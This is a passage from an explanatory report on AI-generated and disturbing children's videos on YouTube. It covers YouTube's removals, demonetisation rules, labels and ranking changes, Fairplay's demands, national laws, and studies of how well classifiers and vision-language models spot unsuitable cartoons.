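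Radesky's suggestions would help with bad videos of any kind. She recommends that children watch in a shared room without headphones, at a regular time and with a clear limit. Parents can hide Shorts where YouTube allows it, block channels through YouTube Kids or a supervised account, and look for particular shows, perhaps ones they loved as children. Some families she has spoken to gave up YouTube, which she considers a normal choice.

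AI videos specifically are harder to avoid, because a parent has to recognise them. Allison Sims, whose two-year-old had learned to scroll through Shorts on her account, told the Times she wouldn't know what to look for except in the most obvious cases. She found several disturbing clips in her daughter's watch history and removed the app from the iPad. Radesky would like YouTube to label AI-generated videos and let parents turn them off.

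## Which measures by YouTube and governments worked?

YouTube's ranking change of July 2019 had the clearest effect on what children watched, cutting one creator's traffic by 98% in three days. The removals of 2017 got more attention but left many disturbing videos online. For a family, the approved list in YouTube Kids is probably the most dependable protection, because it doesn't rely on software to recognise a bad video. YouTube has responded to AI-made videos mainly with labels and advertising rules, but there is little sign so far that either has changed what young children see.

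These measures concern content (which videos may appear or earn money), data (what a company may record about a child) or design (how the product chooses and presents videos).

| Measure | Acts on | Response to Elsagate | Response to AI-made videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Content | Over 150,000 videos in November 2017 | 16 large channels in January 2026 |
| Advertising rules | Content | Ads taken off nearly 2 million videos in 2017 | New guidance in July 2025 and July 2026 |
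| Access | Design | Age restriction in 2017, approved lists in 2018 | A timer for Shorts in 2026 |
| Labels | Content | None | AI labels in 2024, changed in May 2026 |
| Ranking | Design | "Quality family content" update in July 2019 | Viewer surveys, on test in 2026 |
| Law | Varies by country | Chinese campaign in 2018, US data settlement in 2019 | Chinese campaign in 2026 |

### Removing videos and channels

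YouTube's biggest purge came within about three weeks of the New York Times article of 4 November 2017. On 22 November, Johanna Wright, then a vice president at YouTube, announced in *5 ways we're toughening our approach to protect families on YouTube* (Wright, 2017) that the company had closed over 50 channels in the previous week and removed thousands of videos. Five days later, the company told BuzzFeed News that it had closed more than 270 accounts, removed over 150,000 videos and switched off comments on more than 625,000 videos that child predators had targeted.

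YouTube also changed its rules and began to remove videos that might endanger a child on screen, even if the uploader meant no harm. This made it easier to act against family channels such as Toy Freaks. In December, as advertisers withdrew, Wojcicki announced that the number of moderators would rise to 10,000.

Nobody outside YouTube knows how many videos its filters had stopped before the purge, so Dani Di Placido went too far when he argued in Forbes that the number of deletions proved YouTube's algorithms had been "utterly ineffective" at protecting children. The company evidently could find many of these videos once it looked, but it did not keep deleting them at that pace. Of the disturbing videos that Papadamou and colleagues collected about a year after the purge, only a fifth were offline by May 2019.

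YouTube got faster at catching some kinds of video. In the first quarter of 2019, it removed more than 800,000 videos for breaking its child-safety policies, most of them before they had ten views. This is good evidence of speed, but only for videos that YouTube recognised as violations. The count would not include a counterfeit cartoon that its software misclassified as genuine.

YouTube's purge of AI-made videos has been smaller than its Elsagate purge, at least judging by the actions it has made public. In January 2026 it closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views (Constantin, 2026, *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*). A single Elsagate channel, Webs and Tiaras, had four billion views by February 2017. The 2026 closures were part of a campaign against AI slop in general rather than children's videos specifically.

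By late May, Tubefilter (2026) judged that such channels were appearing faster than YouTube could deal with them. We would expect this, given how quickly AI producers can make videos. At Jo Jo Funland's rate of 50 videos a day, a producer could replace 10,000 deleted videos in 200 days, while a team filming one costumed skit a day would need 27 years. Deleting single videos therefore does an AI producer almost no harm, but closing a channel still hurts, because subscribers are harder to replace than videos.

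YouTube often acted soon after journalists contacted it. It removed several of the channels that the BBC flagged in March 2017, and in 2026 it took down the injection clip that the Times had sent. Its spokesperson, Boot Bullwinkle, said the 15 channels the Times named were not on YouTube Kids (Gioino, 2026, *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids*). Rachel Franz of Fairplay called this a "Band-Aid approach", in which YouTube deals with the channels that get press coverage and leaves the rest.

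The record partly supports Franz. But reporters write about the removals that follow their own questions, so press coverage makes the pattern look stronger than it is. In early 2019, YouTube removed hundreds of thousands of videos that almost nobody had seen, and journalists can't have prompted those removals.

### Taking away the advertising money

YouTube tried to cut off the Elsagate producers' income months before the purge. In June 2017 it told creators that it would remove advertisements from any video that showed family characters behaving in a violent, offensive or otherwise inappropriate way, even as a joke. According to Wright, it had done this to three million videos by 22 November, and to another 500,000 under a stricter reading of the rule. Five days later the company gave BuzzFeed News a lower figure of nearly two million videos, along with over 50,000 channels, "masquerading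 as family-friendly content". The lower figure may have left out parodies plainly meant for adults.

Whichever figure is right, the rule did not solve the problem. It had been in force for five months when the Times found parents whose children had seen these videos on YouTube Kids. A demonetised video stays online, and the recommender can still show it to a child. Demonetising works more slowly, by giving producers less reason to make new ones.

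In late 2021 YouTube began to tie the income of children's channels to separate quality rules. Its help page on monetisation lists six kinds of low-quality video, and most of the faults described so far fit at least one.

| YouTube's category | A video that would seem to fit |
|---|---|
| Strange use of children's characters | The counterfeit *Peppa Pig* with the giant needle |
| Encouraging negative behaviours | The AI-made car song without seat belts |
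| Deceptively educational | The vowel lesson that shows consonants |
| Hard to follow | A cartoon whose characters keep changing clothes |
| Sensational or misleading | A finger-family video with a title full of popular keywords |
| Heavily promotional | A toy-unboxing video |

YouTube notes that videos in the "hard to follow" group often come from "mass production or autogeneration". A single bad video may lose some or all of its advertising, and a channel that mostly makes such videos may lose its place in the Partner Program.

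So YouTube already had rules against paying for most of this material before generative tools made it cheap to produce. Checking compliance is difficult because, YouTube says, its reviewers can't watch every video. They may look instead at a channel's main theme, its newest and most-viewed videos, and those with the most watch time. This is sensible because it concentrates on what people see, but reviewers have a good chance of missing a mistake halfway through one of 10,000 videos.

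YouTube's rules against "inauthentic content" apply to videos for all ages. In July 2025 YouTube renamed the policy, which had used the term "repetitious content", and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos, which it said had never been eligible for advertising money. The examples on its help page now include AI-generated videos that follow a generic template and add nothing original.

A year later YouTube changed the name again, to "generic or repetitive content", and described three kinds of video that can't earn money: repetitive videos, videos in which AI-generated "experts" give advice on subjects such as health, and "unsatisfying or off-putting" videos. The last kind includes animals in exaggerated distress, disturbing themes without a coherent story, and unrelated AI clips joined together to shock. Several AI-made children's videos closely match these descriptions.

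Press reports treated the change as a crackdown. TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) dates it to 16 July. But Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) quotes a YouTube spokesperson as saying, "This is not a new policy". If that is right, AI slop spread while YouTube's rules already barred much of it from earning money, and clearer wording will help only if YouTube also enforces its rules better. A count of the children's channels that have lost income since July would show how much has changed.

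Repetition is also a poor test of a children's video, because toddlers like it and a good nursery-rhyme series may use the same format many times. YouTube allows a shared format if an average viewer can tell that the substance differs from one video to the next. Jo Jo Funland's videos show children riding without seat belts, but they could still meet that standard by singing about cars one day and teeth the next.

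Falling costs make demonetising less effective. If a video earns V × R / 1,000 on average and costs C, YouTube makes it unprofitable only by stopping at least this share of the income:

share = 1 − C / (V × R / 1,000)

If a costumed skit costs $1,000 to make and earns $2,000, YouTube has to stop half of the income to remove the profit. The more cautious estimate for AI-made children's videos put average earnings at about $17. At that rate, YouTube would have to stop 59% of the income from a clip that costs $7, and 94% from a fully automated clip that costs $1. These averages are uncertain, but the cheaper videos are to make, the fewer YouTube can miss before making them becomes profitable.

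Suspending a whole channel partly avoids this problem because it stops the income from every video at once. YouTube also bars suspended producers from opening new channels or using their other ones to get round the penalty. That rule works only when YouTube recognises the same people under another name, and the Quebec producers ran many near-identical channels.

The crackdown has also hurt people who don't use AI. Constantin reports complaints from "faceless" creators, who make their videos by hand but never appear on screen, that YouTube's ranking now favours channels with a visible host. Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, described a narrower aim, which was to separate creators who use AI to improve original work from operators who mass-produce similar videos for advertising revenue. If the creators are right about the ranking, children's animators have reason to worry, since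 most cartoons have no host.

YouTube has gone further with music. On 4 December 2026 it announced that fully AI-generated songs would no longer get a share of the subscription money it pays to artists, though they could still earn from advertisements. It has also been recommending low-quality AI music less often. *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* (Flynn, 2026) quotes Waleed Diab, who runs YouTube's recorded-music business, as saying the company prefers "guardrails" to removing a whole category. Other services are stricter. Tidal said it would ban fully AI-generated music from 9 December, and Deezer leaves it out of recommendations.

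The announcement did not cover children's videos. One likely reason YouTube treated music differently is that AI songs are paid from the same pool of money as songs by human musicians, who have record companies to complain on their behalf. But the music rules show that YouTube is willing to treat AI-made work differently in payments and recommendations.

### Age limits, approved lists and Shorts

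In November 2017 YouTube also began to age-restrict videos that combined children's characters with mature themes or adult humour, so that only logged-in users over 18 could watch them. This was a reasonable way to handle parodies in the "YouTube Poop" tradition, because the adults they were meant for could still watch them.

The age limit protects toddlers less than it seems to. YouTube applied it after someone had flagged a video, so some children could see the video first. A three-year-old on a parent's tablet is also often using a logged-in adult's account, which the limit doesn't block. Five years later, Newsweek found no age limits on any of the violent horror-game cartoons it examined.

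An approved list in YouTube Kids has neither weakness, and it works equally well whether a bad video was filmed with an actor in a Spider-Man costume or made with an image generator.

The drawback of YouTube Kids is that few toddlers use it, as Woods and colleagues found. YouTube did report a record number of weekly viewers for the app, in the tens of millions, around the time of its 2019 settlement over children's data. Probably not many parents have switched on the approved list.

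YouTube says it keeps most AI-made videos out of YouTube Kids by admitting them only from "a small set of high-quality channels". Fairplay replies that AI-generated videos are clearly in the app. Both statements could be true. YouTube could publish the names of the channels to help outsiders judge its claim.

Restricted modes can also annoy adults so much that they stop using them. TMTPost reports that children in China easily unlock the "youth mode" on video apps, and that parents who keep switching between modes get their own accounts locked.

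In January 2026 YouTube announced a timer that lets parents of children on supervised accounts limit scrolling through Shorts, and said that parents would later be able to set it to zero. That month its chief executive also promised, in the company's annual letter (YouTube, 2026), that new accounts for children would become easier to set up. Setting the timer to zero would keep a child away from the feed that the Times examined. Any other limit reduces how much a child watches but doesn't change the mix of videos, and the Times came across plenty of AI-made videos in a single 15-minute session.

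YouTube still has no setting that lets parents block only AI-made videos. In November 2026, *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) suggested only partial remedies, such as spending less time on Shorts or paying for YouTube Premium to avoid AI-generated advertisements.

### Labels that leave out cartoons

In early 2026, YouTube's labels would have been little help to a parent trying to avoid AI-made cartoons. The original rule, announced in 2024 in YouTube's *How we're helping creators disclose altered or synthetic content*, required creators to disclose AI only in videos that a viewer could easily mistake for a real person, place or event. Animated or "clearly unrealistic" videos were exempt.

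The rule makes sense as protection against deception, since a fake video of a politician taking a bribe can mislead people and viewers know that a cartoon isn't real. But parents have a different reason to want a label on a children's cartoon. They want to know whether a person checked it, because an animated lesson can be full of mistakes even if viewers know it isn't real footage.

Even when a video needed a label, the label was not prominent. In the spring of 2026 it was usually in the description, which viewers had to open. According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, only people on phones and tablets would see it there for the time being.

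In May, YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) announced that the label on photorealistic AI videos would move to directly below the player, or onto the picture itself in Shorts. YouTube's software also began to add labels when a creator had not said whether a realistic video used AI. Creators can usually remove a label that they think is wrong, but not if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools, or if the file carries C2PA metadata, a standard record of how a file was made, showing that AI generated the whole video.

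These measures changed little for cartoons. YouTube's guidance as of October, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, still exempts unrealistic videos from disclosure. An animated AI video may carry a label, but only in the expanded description. Fairplay's *Statement on YouTube's Pledge to Clearly Label AI Videos* calls the new labels insufficient because they leave out most of the "animated junk" in children's feeds.

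Creators now have to disclose AI-generated music if it is the main focus of a video, an exception that could matter for nursery rhymes. The conditions that Tubefilter's *200 experts tell YouTube to stop recommending AI slop to kids* (2026) quoted in April did not include this requirement. Read literally, the October rule covers an animated sing-along with an AI-generated song, even though its pictures are exempt. The label would probably still be in the description, where few parents would look.

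YouTube Kids had no AI labels in the spring. YouTube said in April that it was developing some, but the automatic labels it introduced in May did not extend to the app, according to projuktizonebd's *AI content to be automatically labeled on YouTube* (2026), a repost of a Mashable article. Most of the app's youngest users couldn't read a label, but it could still help a parent or give YouTube a signal for a filter. YouTube doesn't currently use labels as such a signal, since it says that a label alone doesn't affect how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money.

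### Fairplay's letter and YouTube's reply

Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, made the most detailed public demands. On 1 April 2026, five weeks after the Times investigation, it sent the letter *AI-Generated Content for Kids* (2026) to the heads of Google and YouTube. It had the backing of 135 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, and around 100 individual experts. YouTube had met few of the letter's six demands by the end of the year.

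| Demand | What YouTube had said or done |
|---|---|
| Label all AI-generated videos | Prominent labels since May, for photorealistic videos only |
| Ban them from YouTube Kids | Says it admits them from a small set of channels |
| Ban AI-generated "Made for Kids" videos from the main site | Restricts the income of some, but has not banned them |
| Stop recommending AI-generated videos to under-18s | Says a label alone does not affect recommendations |
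| Give parents a switch to turn them off | No such switch in November |
| Stop investing in AI-made children's videos | Google had recently put $1 million into Animaj, an AI animation studio |

Bullwinkle answered that YouTube had "high standards" for YouTube Kids, that parents could block channels, and that creators had to disclose realistic AI content, according to The Star's *Advocacy groups urge YouTube to protect kids from 'AI slop' videos* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press report. These measures don't address the main complaint, because blocking a channel helps only after a parent has noticed it, and the disclosure rule didn't cover animation. They also do little for the many toddlers who watch the main app.

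Fairplay's case also has weak points. In a footnote to its letter, Fairplay states that 85% of children under 12 use YouTube daily, but in Pew's survey 85% was the share whose parents said the child watched it at all. In the same letter, Fairplay presents the 40% from one Times session as a general rate and attributes Kapwing's estimate of $4.25 million a year for one channel to several channels.

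The proposed bans are simple to state, but they depend on how a video was made rather than whether it suits a child. They would remove an accurate, carefully checked AI-made counting song but would not cover a hand-drawn cartoon of a pig being tortured, which would be left to YouTube's other rules. Fairplay could reply that most AI-made videos for young children are poor, that no research shows they are good for children, and that a small child loses little by missing the good ones. That argument is fair for YouTube Kids, where children already have plenty to watch, but weaker for YouTube as a whole, where the company would first have to decide how much use of AI makes a video AI-generated.

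The parental switch that Fairplay demands would avoid most of these difficulties because families could choose for themselves, but it would work only as well as YouTube could recognise AI-made animation.

### Changing what the ranking rewards

The July 2019 update remains the best example of a design measure with a large, measurable effect. YouTube made the change during its talks with the Federal Trade Commission, so pressure from the regulator may have influenced the decision more than any particular article did.

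The update also caused some makers of educational videos to lose much of their audience, as Nathan Laud found. Producers may never learn why a video dropped in the ranking, whereas they can at least ask which rule a removed video broke.

YouTube had no comparable update for AI-made children's videos by mid-2026, but it was testing a survey that asked viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. Constantin reports worries that viewers may mistake human work for AI and that Google might use the answers to train its own video generators.

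Like YouTube's earlier satisfaction surveys, this one can't reach toddlers. Adults' answers can train the software to recognise fake celebrity news, but not necessarily a song with the wrong vowels. YouTube could get more useful answers by showing parents a few videos from their child's viewing history and asking about them.

In spring 2025 YouTube formed a voluntary coalition with nearly 20 producers and distributors of children's programmes, including The Wiggles and Moonbug, which owns CoComelon, to limit the spread of low-quality videos. The coalition seems to have achieved little, since the Times and Kapwing found large amounts of AI-made children's video a year later, though the problem might have been worse without it.

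### What the laws cover

The biggest legal penalty of the Elsagate period was over children's privacy, not disturbing videos. In April 2018, 23 advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission that YouTube was collecting children's data without their parents' consent. They pointed out that YouTube had advertised its popularity with children to the toymakers Hasbro and Mattel. In September 2019 the company agreed to pay $170 million, about four days' worth of the roughly $15 billion in advertising it sold that year.

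The settlement led YouTube to introduce the "Made for Kids" label and, from January 2020, to stop personalised advertising on videos that carry it. This improved children's privacy but not the videos themselves, because a counterfeit cartoon can carry the label as easily as a genuine one.

Ending targeted advertising on children's videos may have favoured cheap videos. Advertisers usually pay less for advertisements that they can't target. If the rate fell from $1 to 50 cents per thousand views, a carefully made episode that cost $20,000 would need 40 million views to break even instead of 20 million, while an AI clip that cost $1 would need 2,000 instead of 1,000. It is much easier for a producer to get another thousand views than another 20 million. YouTube warned that the changes would have a "significant impact" on people who made good children's videos, and set up a $100 million fund,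 spread over three years, for original children's programmes.

The label was meant to protect children's data, but YouTube's software also wrongly applied it to some videos with drugs, swearing, sexual content or violence, presenting them as children's videos. Some creators said they could not correct the mistake. The commission could in principle fine a channel up to $42,530 for each mislabelled video. But Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, one of its members, objected that many children's channels were outside the United States and beyond its practical reach. The Elsagate producers in Vietnam would have been among them.

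More recently, American courts have considered how platforms are designed. In March 2026 a California jury found that YouTube had designed its platform to hook young users without concern for their well-being, and found Meta liable on the same counts. The verdict concerns addiction, so it would apply even to a feed of excellent cartoons. If other juries agree, companies will have a financial reason to reconsider features such as autoplay.

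China has acted directly against the content. After the January 2018 campaign against Elsagate-style clips, its broadcasting regulator ran a month-long campaign against "AI-altered" videos in early 2026. It ordered platforms to remove disturbing cartoons adapted from characters popular with children, and then made the checks permanent. According to TMTPost, platforms have removed about 400,000 items and suspended or closed 1,030 accounts in 2026. These numbers cover violations involving minors in general, although the article uses them to measure how many disturbing AI cartoons there were.

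The campaign had some success. TMTPost reports that the AI soap operas about adulterous fruit have disappeared from Chinese sites, along with a series about monsters such as a cactus-elephant that schoolchildren had been imitating. New series soon replaced them, with different characters, keywords and accounts. The order also might cover a harmless fan cartoon of a famous character if an official found it strange enough, but would not cover an original AI cartoon that taught a dangerous lesson.

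European law puts more of the burden on the platforms. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security, and bans ads targeted at minors using profiles of them. The largest platforms, including YouTube, must also assess and reduce the risks that their services and recommender systems pose to minors. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

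In July 2025 the European Commission added non-binding guidelines on protecting minors. They advise platforms to give more weight in their recommendations to what young users say they want than to what their behaviour suggests. This could help a 14-year-old who asks to see fewer diet videos. A two-year-old gives almost no such feedback, so designers of a toddler's feed can do little with this advice unless they ask the parents.

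In Britain, the children's duties of the Online Safety Act took effect in the same month. Services that children are likely to use must assess the risks to them and protect them from several kinds of harmful content, and Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The Act covers videos that realistically depict serious violence against a fictional creature, but lawyers could dispute whether a cartoon pig in a dentist's chair is realistic. Most AI slop, such as a song about "Ribio Island", contains no violence and would fall outside that category.

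Both laws also depend on the platform knowing that a child is watching. The Digital Services Act explicitly does not require companies to collect more personal data to find out whether a user is a minor, which protects everyone's privacy. But YouTube can't distinguish a toddler using a parent's account from an adult unless it infers that a child is watching from the viewing history, for example from nursery rhymes.

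## Can software judge whether a video suits a young child?

Most of the measures YouTube and regulators have tried depend on telling good cartoons from bad ones. The software researchers have tested is accurate enough to narrow down what a person should check, but it makes too many mistakes to choose what a three-year-old sees without human review.

Titles, tags and famous characters do little to help software identify disturbing videos, because harmless videos use the same ones. *Malicious or Benign?* (2023), by Khan, Qaisar and colleagues, explains that malicious children's videos can look much like educational ones but add scary characters, violent motion and disturbing noises. A program therefore has to examine the video itself, and some faults are much harder to find than others.

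| Fault | What the program has to do |
|---|---|
| The dentist has a giant needle | Recognise an object in one frame |
| A child crossing the road turns into a balloon | Compare frames several seconds apart |
| A wolf cub hatches from an egg | Know how wolves are born |
| A song has the line "green means right" | Listen to the words and know the correct ones |
| A teacher eats raw elderberries | Know that raw elderberries are toxic |

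The balloon and the wolf cub come from AI-made videos that Zhang describes. A single frame of the wolf cub video might show only a cub beside a broken shell, which could come from a good cartoon. The needle isn't conclusive either, since a good cartoon about vaccination also has one. A filter built to find nudity or blood would probably pass all five videos.

### Learning from one wave of videos

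The classifier in Papadamou's thesis judged videos by their titles, tags, thumbnails and statistics. In *Combating the Elsagate Phenomenon* (2019), Ishikawa, Bollis and Avila objected that an uploader could easily fool such a program by giving a nasty video an innocent title and thumbnail. They built a classifier that analyzed the images in the video itself.

Researchers collected 1,396 Elsagate cartoons from channels that Reddit users had reported and 1,898 harmless ones from official channels such as Disney's and Cartoon Network's, 285 hours of video in total. Their program took one frame per second from each video and read its motion vectors, the records in a compressed video file of how each small block of the picture moves between frames. Neural networks turned the frames into one list of numbers and the motion vectors into another. A simpler classifier estimated from each list how likely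 the video was to be Elsagate, and the program averaged the two estimates.

The researchers trained several networks small enough to run on a phone, using videos from February 2018. They then tested two of the best on videos they collected seven months later.

| Network | Accuracy on February videos | Accuracy on September videos |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 96.1% | 62.0% |
| NASNet | 95.3% | 92.6% |

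Accuracy here is the average of two shares, the Elsagate videos that the program caught and the harmless ones that it passed, so guessing would score about 50%. Ishikawa and colleagues considered misses unacceptable and false alarms less harmful, so they also reported a score that counts each miss four times as heavily as a false alarm:

F₂ = 5C / (5C + 4M + W)

where C is the number of Elsagate videos caught, M the number missed and W the number of harmless videos wrongly flagged. NASNet scored 0.887 on the September videos and SqueezeNet 0.378. Together with the accuracies, these scores imply that NASNet missed about 37 of the 278 Elsagate videos and wrongly flagged about 5 of the 331 harmless ones. SqueezeNet missed about 185, or two-thirds of them.

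The main difference was that the researchers had retrained NASNet on the cartoons, while SqueezeNet still used features learned from ordinary photographs. But NASNet may also have learned partly to recognise a style. Its harmless examples all came from official channels and its Elsagate examples from channels on one Reddit thread, so it could have scored well by telling expensive animation from cheap. Most of the videos the networks got wrong were nursery or counting rhymes, which appeared in both groups and differed mainly in quality. The 92.6% is also slightly inflated, because the researchers used the September videos to choose between the two networks.

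SqueezeNet's collapse shows that a program can score well on old videos and still fail on new ones. AI-made cartoons look different again, and a program trained in 2018 had none in its training data. Some training collections are also small, with clips too short for most stories. *Video-Based MPAA Rating Prediction* (2025) trained a program to predict American film ratings from 323 clips of 11 to 25 seconds.

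### Asking questions before judging

A vision-language model takes in pictures or video frames and answers in text. It doesn't need thousands of examples of each fault, because someone can describe the fault to it in words.

Mi and colleagues tested several of these models on CAVSR, the 605 AI-made videos that child-education specialists had labelled. The 26 risk labels fall into six categories, with an emphasis on emotional upset, false ideas, distorted values and dangerous behaviour that a child might copy.

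The researchers also designed a review method, QVRS-E, in which one model plays four roles. For the cartoon about the pig at the dentist, it would run roughly like this:

1. The program takes 64 evenly spaced frames, and the vision agent describes the scene.
2. The question agent looks up rules written by experts and notes from similar past reviews. It then asks questions that the frames can answer, such as whether the dentist is holding anything frightening.
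3. The vision agent answers from the frames.
4. The review agent decides whether the answers are sufficient. If they aren't, it suggests what to ask next, and the questioning continues.
5. The summary agent compares the answers with the experts' rules and writes a report on the risks.
6. The program saves the most useful questions for later reviews.

Mi and colleagues compared the models' labels with the specialists'. Their main score is

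F1 = 2C / (2C + M + W)

where C is the number of labels that a model got right, M the number it missed and W the number it wrongly added. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | F1 with 26 labels | F1 with 6 categories | Videos with a correct label (of 26) in the first three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.12 | 0.32 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with QVRS-E | 0.32 | 0.52 | 65% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.24 | 0.42 | 55% |
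| Qwen3-VL-8B with QVRS-E | 0.45 | 0.70 | 83% |
| GLM-4.6V-flash | 0.30 | 0.48 | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.59 | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.50 | 0.75 | 84% |

The questioning helped a lot. With it, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that anyone can download and run on a single graphics processor, overtook OpenAI's GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 3 Flash still did best without the questioning, which the researchers did not try on it. But its F1 score was only 0.50, which means that for every label it got right, it missed or wrongly added two others.

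Giving Qwen3-VL-8B only the experts' rules raised its score on the six categories from 0.42 to 0.68, almost as high as with the full method. The questioning mattered more for the 26 detailed labels, where the model scored 0.36 with the rules alone and 0.45 with the full method. A platform that only needs to identify the broad category of problem in a video could therefore start by writing clear rules.

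CAVSR contains few good videos, so it can't show how often the models would reject one. Gemini's first three guesses included a correct category for 91% of the videos, so at least 91% had something wrong with them.

Mi and colleagues don't give separate scores for each kind of risk, but they describe typical mistakes. Both the plain model and the full method detected a two-headed cat that stayed in view. The plain model missed the problem in a realistic scene with people and an impossible hybrid creature, but the full method's questioning uncovered it. Both missed a fault that appeared only for a moment. The full method also flagged a harmless cartoon pig because it moved stiffly, which suggests it could wrongly flag shows like *Peppa Pig*.

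Brief faults are even harder to catch in longer videos. In a 12-minute video, 64 frames are about 11 seconds apart, so a two-second shot has only an 18% chance of appearing in one. In the 715-minute compilation that Woods and colleagues found, the frames would be 11 minutes apart. *YouthCare* (2025), a screening tool for families that uses GPT-4o, divides long videos into segments and examines each one, which helps but costs more. QVRS-E also works only from pictures, so it would miss a wrong word in a song unless the word appeared on screen. Laura June recognised the false *Peppa Pig* by its voices, which QVRS-E would not analyse.

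### Other tests of these models

Models also made many mistakes in tests on other kinds of video. *VF-Eval* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on four tasks involving AI-made videos, including noticing errors and naming their type. Even the best model, GPT-4.1, did not do consistently well.

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Saffari and Pierri compared four models with native-speaking annotators on 300 TikTok videos from France, Italy and Sweden. They measured agreement with κ, on which Papadamou and colleagues' human labellers scored 0.60 for a different task. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.42 when it received eight frames along with the caption and a transcript. It scored only 0.17 with the text alone, so the pictures mattered. Giving it the whole video cost about twice as much and lowered its score slightly,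 to 0.38.

The accounts in this study had stated ages of 13 to 40, so the results may not apply to toddlers' cartoons. But the study shows that such checks are now cheap, since checking some 6,000 short videos in two different ways cost about $50, or less than a cent per video. The companies' own safety filters blocked 1.1% of requests, so the audit undercounted the most explicit material. A children's filter would need to treat a blocked request as a warning sign.

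All the vision-language models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably do better, so the scores are weak evidence of the technology's limits.

### Show unless flagged, or hide unless approved?

How accurate the software has to be depends on what the platform does when it is unsure. Suppose a video has a probability *p* of being unsuitable. Let *M* be the harm if a child sees an unsuitable video, and *F* the loss if a child can't see a suitable one. Showing the video costs *pM* on average, and hiding it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. The platform should therefore show the video only if

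p < F / (F + M)

If showing an unsuitable video is ten times as bad as hiding a suitable one, the platform should hide any video with more than a 1/11, or about 9%, chance of being unsuitable. Hiding a suitable video can matter a lot on the main YouTube site, where an adult may want that particular video. It matters less for a three-year-old, who can watch another good cartoon about a dentist. If that makes showing an unsuitable video 1,000 times as bad as hiding a suitable one, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

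In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), Subasi and Chudziak rebuilt a published program that screens TikTok clips for child safety. Their version wrongly flagged 10% of the safe clips and passed 3.4% of the harmful ones. Suppose YouTube used a program with the same error rates on a million children's videos, of which 5% were unsuitable, about the rate Papadamou and colleagues found when they checked the results of ordinary children's searches by hand.

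| | Unsuitable videos | Suitable videos |
|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Passed by the software | 1,700 | 855,000 |
| Flagged by the software | 48,300 | 95,000 |

If YouTube shows every video the software passes, children can reach 1,700 unsuitable ones. If a reviewer instead picks 1,000 of those videos at random and watches them, about two will be unsuitable, and the reviewer has a good chance of noticing both. The software also rejects 95,000 suitable videos, but children lose almost nothing, because 855,000 remain and the list needs only 1,000.

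Error rates for toddlers' videos would probably be higher, because the TikTok program screened for suicide, adult content and other harmful material, which is easier to recognise than a lesson that gets the vowels wrong.

The human reviewer matters because an "approved" list is no safer than a filter if the same software approves the videos by the same standard. Software working alone could use a much stricter standard, since 9,500 good videos would remain even if it rejected 99% of them. At 12 minutes each, that is 1,900 hours. But strictness helps only with faults that the software can partly detect. If it has no information that raw elderberries are toxic, it will rate the video of the teacher eating them as safe, however strict the standard is.

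Showing videos by default also rewards persistence. If a producer uploads 50 harmful videos a day, and each independently has a 3.4% chance of getting past the software, there is an 82% chance that at least one gets through on any given day. Parents can report these videos, but usually only after a child has seen them.

YouTube's *Best practices for kids & family content* says that high-quality "made for kids" videos will rank higher in recommendations. This harms producers less than hiding doubtful videos would, but a child can still find the lower-quality ones.

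### Small producers and small languages

Hiding videos until somebody approves them protects children but harms some producers. A reviewer who watches 30 hours a week gets through 150 videos of 12 minutes. If 10,000 small producers each submitted one, ten reviewers would need almost seven weeks. They might well start with producers they recognize, and a newcomer with a good cartoon would earn nothing while waiting.

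If reviewers cost $20 an hour, checking a 12-minute video costs $4, or $40,000 for all 10,000 videos. YouTube could easily pay that. Charging producers the $4 instead would discourage people who mass-produce clips for $1 each, and would hardly affect a studio that spends $20,000 on an episode. But it could also discourage amateurs who draw by hand. They may have as few viewers as the median AI-made children's video in Mintz and Bozzi's sample, which would have earned only about $2.50.

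Approving whole channels would be quicker but less reliable. If 5% of a channel's videos are unsuitable, a reviewer who watches ten at random has a 40% chance of seeing at least one unsuitable video. The channel can also change after approval.

False alarms matter more in small languages, because a child can't easily replace a rejected video with another in the same language. Suppose a language has only 300 suitable children's videos. A filter that wrongly rejects 10% of them removes 30 videos, or six hours of viewing if they average 12 minutes each. A filter that wrongly rejects 99% leaves three videos.

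The software may also read less of a clip's text in some languages than in others. The TikTok classifier that Subasi and Chudziak rebuilt reads only the first 64 word pieces (words or fragments of words) of each clip's speech and on-screen text. Vietnamese text breaks into more pieces than English text of the same length, so the classifier read a median of 57% of the text in Vietnamese clips and 76% in English ones.

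Subasi and Chudziak did not find a clear difference between the program's decisions on Vietnamese and English clips. It wrongly flagged 9.9% of the safe Vietnamese clips and 8.7% of the safe English ones, but there were only 46 safe English clips, too few to reveal a moderate gap. Most of the clips were in Vietnamese, so the program could do worse in a language with little training material.

Human reviewers are unevenly distributed too. Saffari and Pierri cite figures for 2023 and 2024 showing that TikTok had about 620 moderators for French, 396 for Italian and 98 for Swedish. Relative to population, Sweden has about as many as France. But one reviewer needs about seven weeks to check 1,000 videos, however few children speak the language. A public broadcaster might be willing to do this work for a language with few speakers when a global company isn't.

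### Does it help to know that AI made a video?

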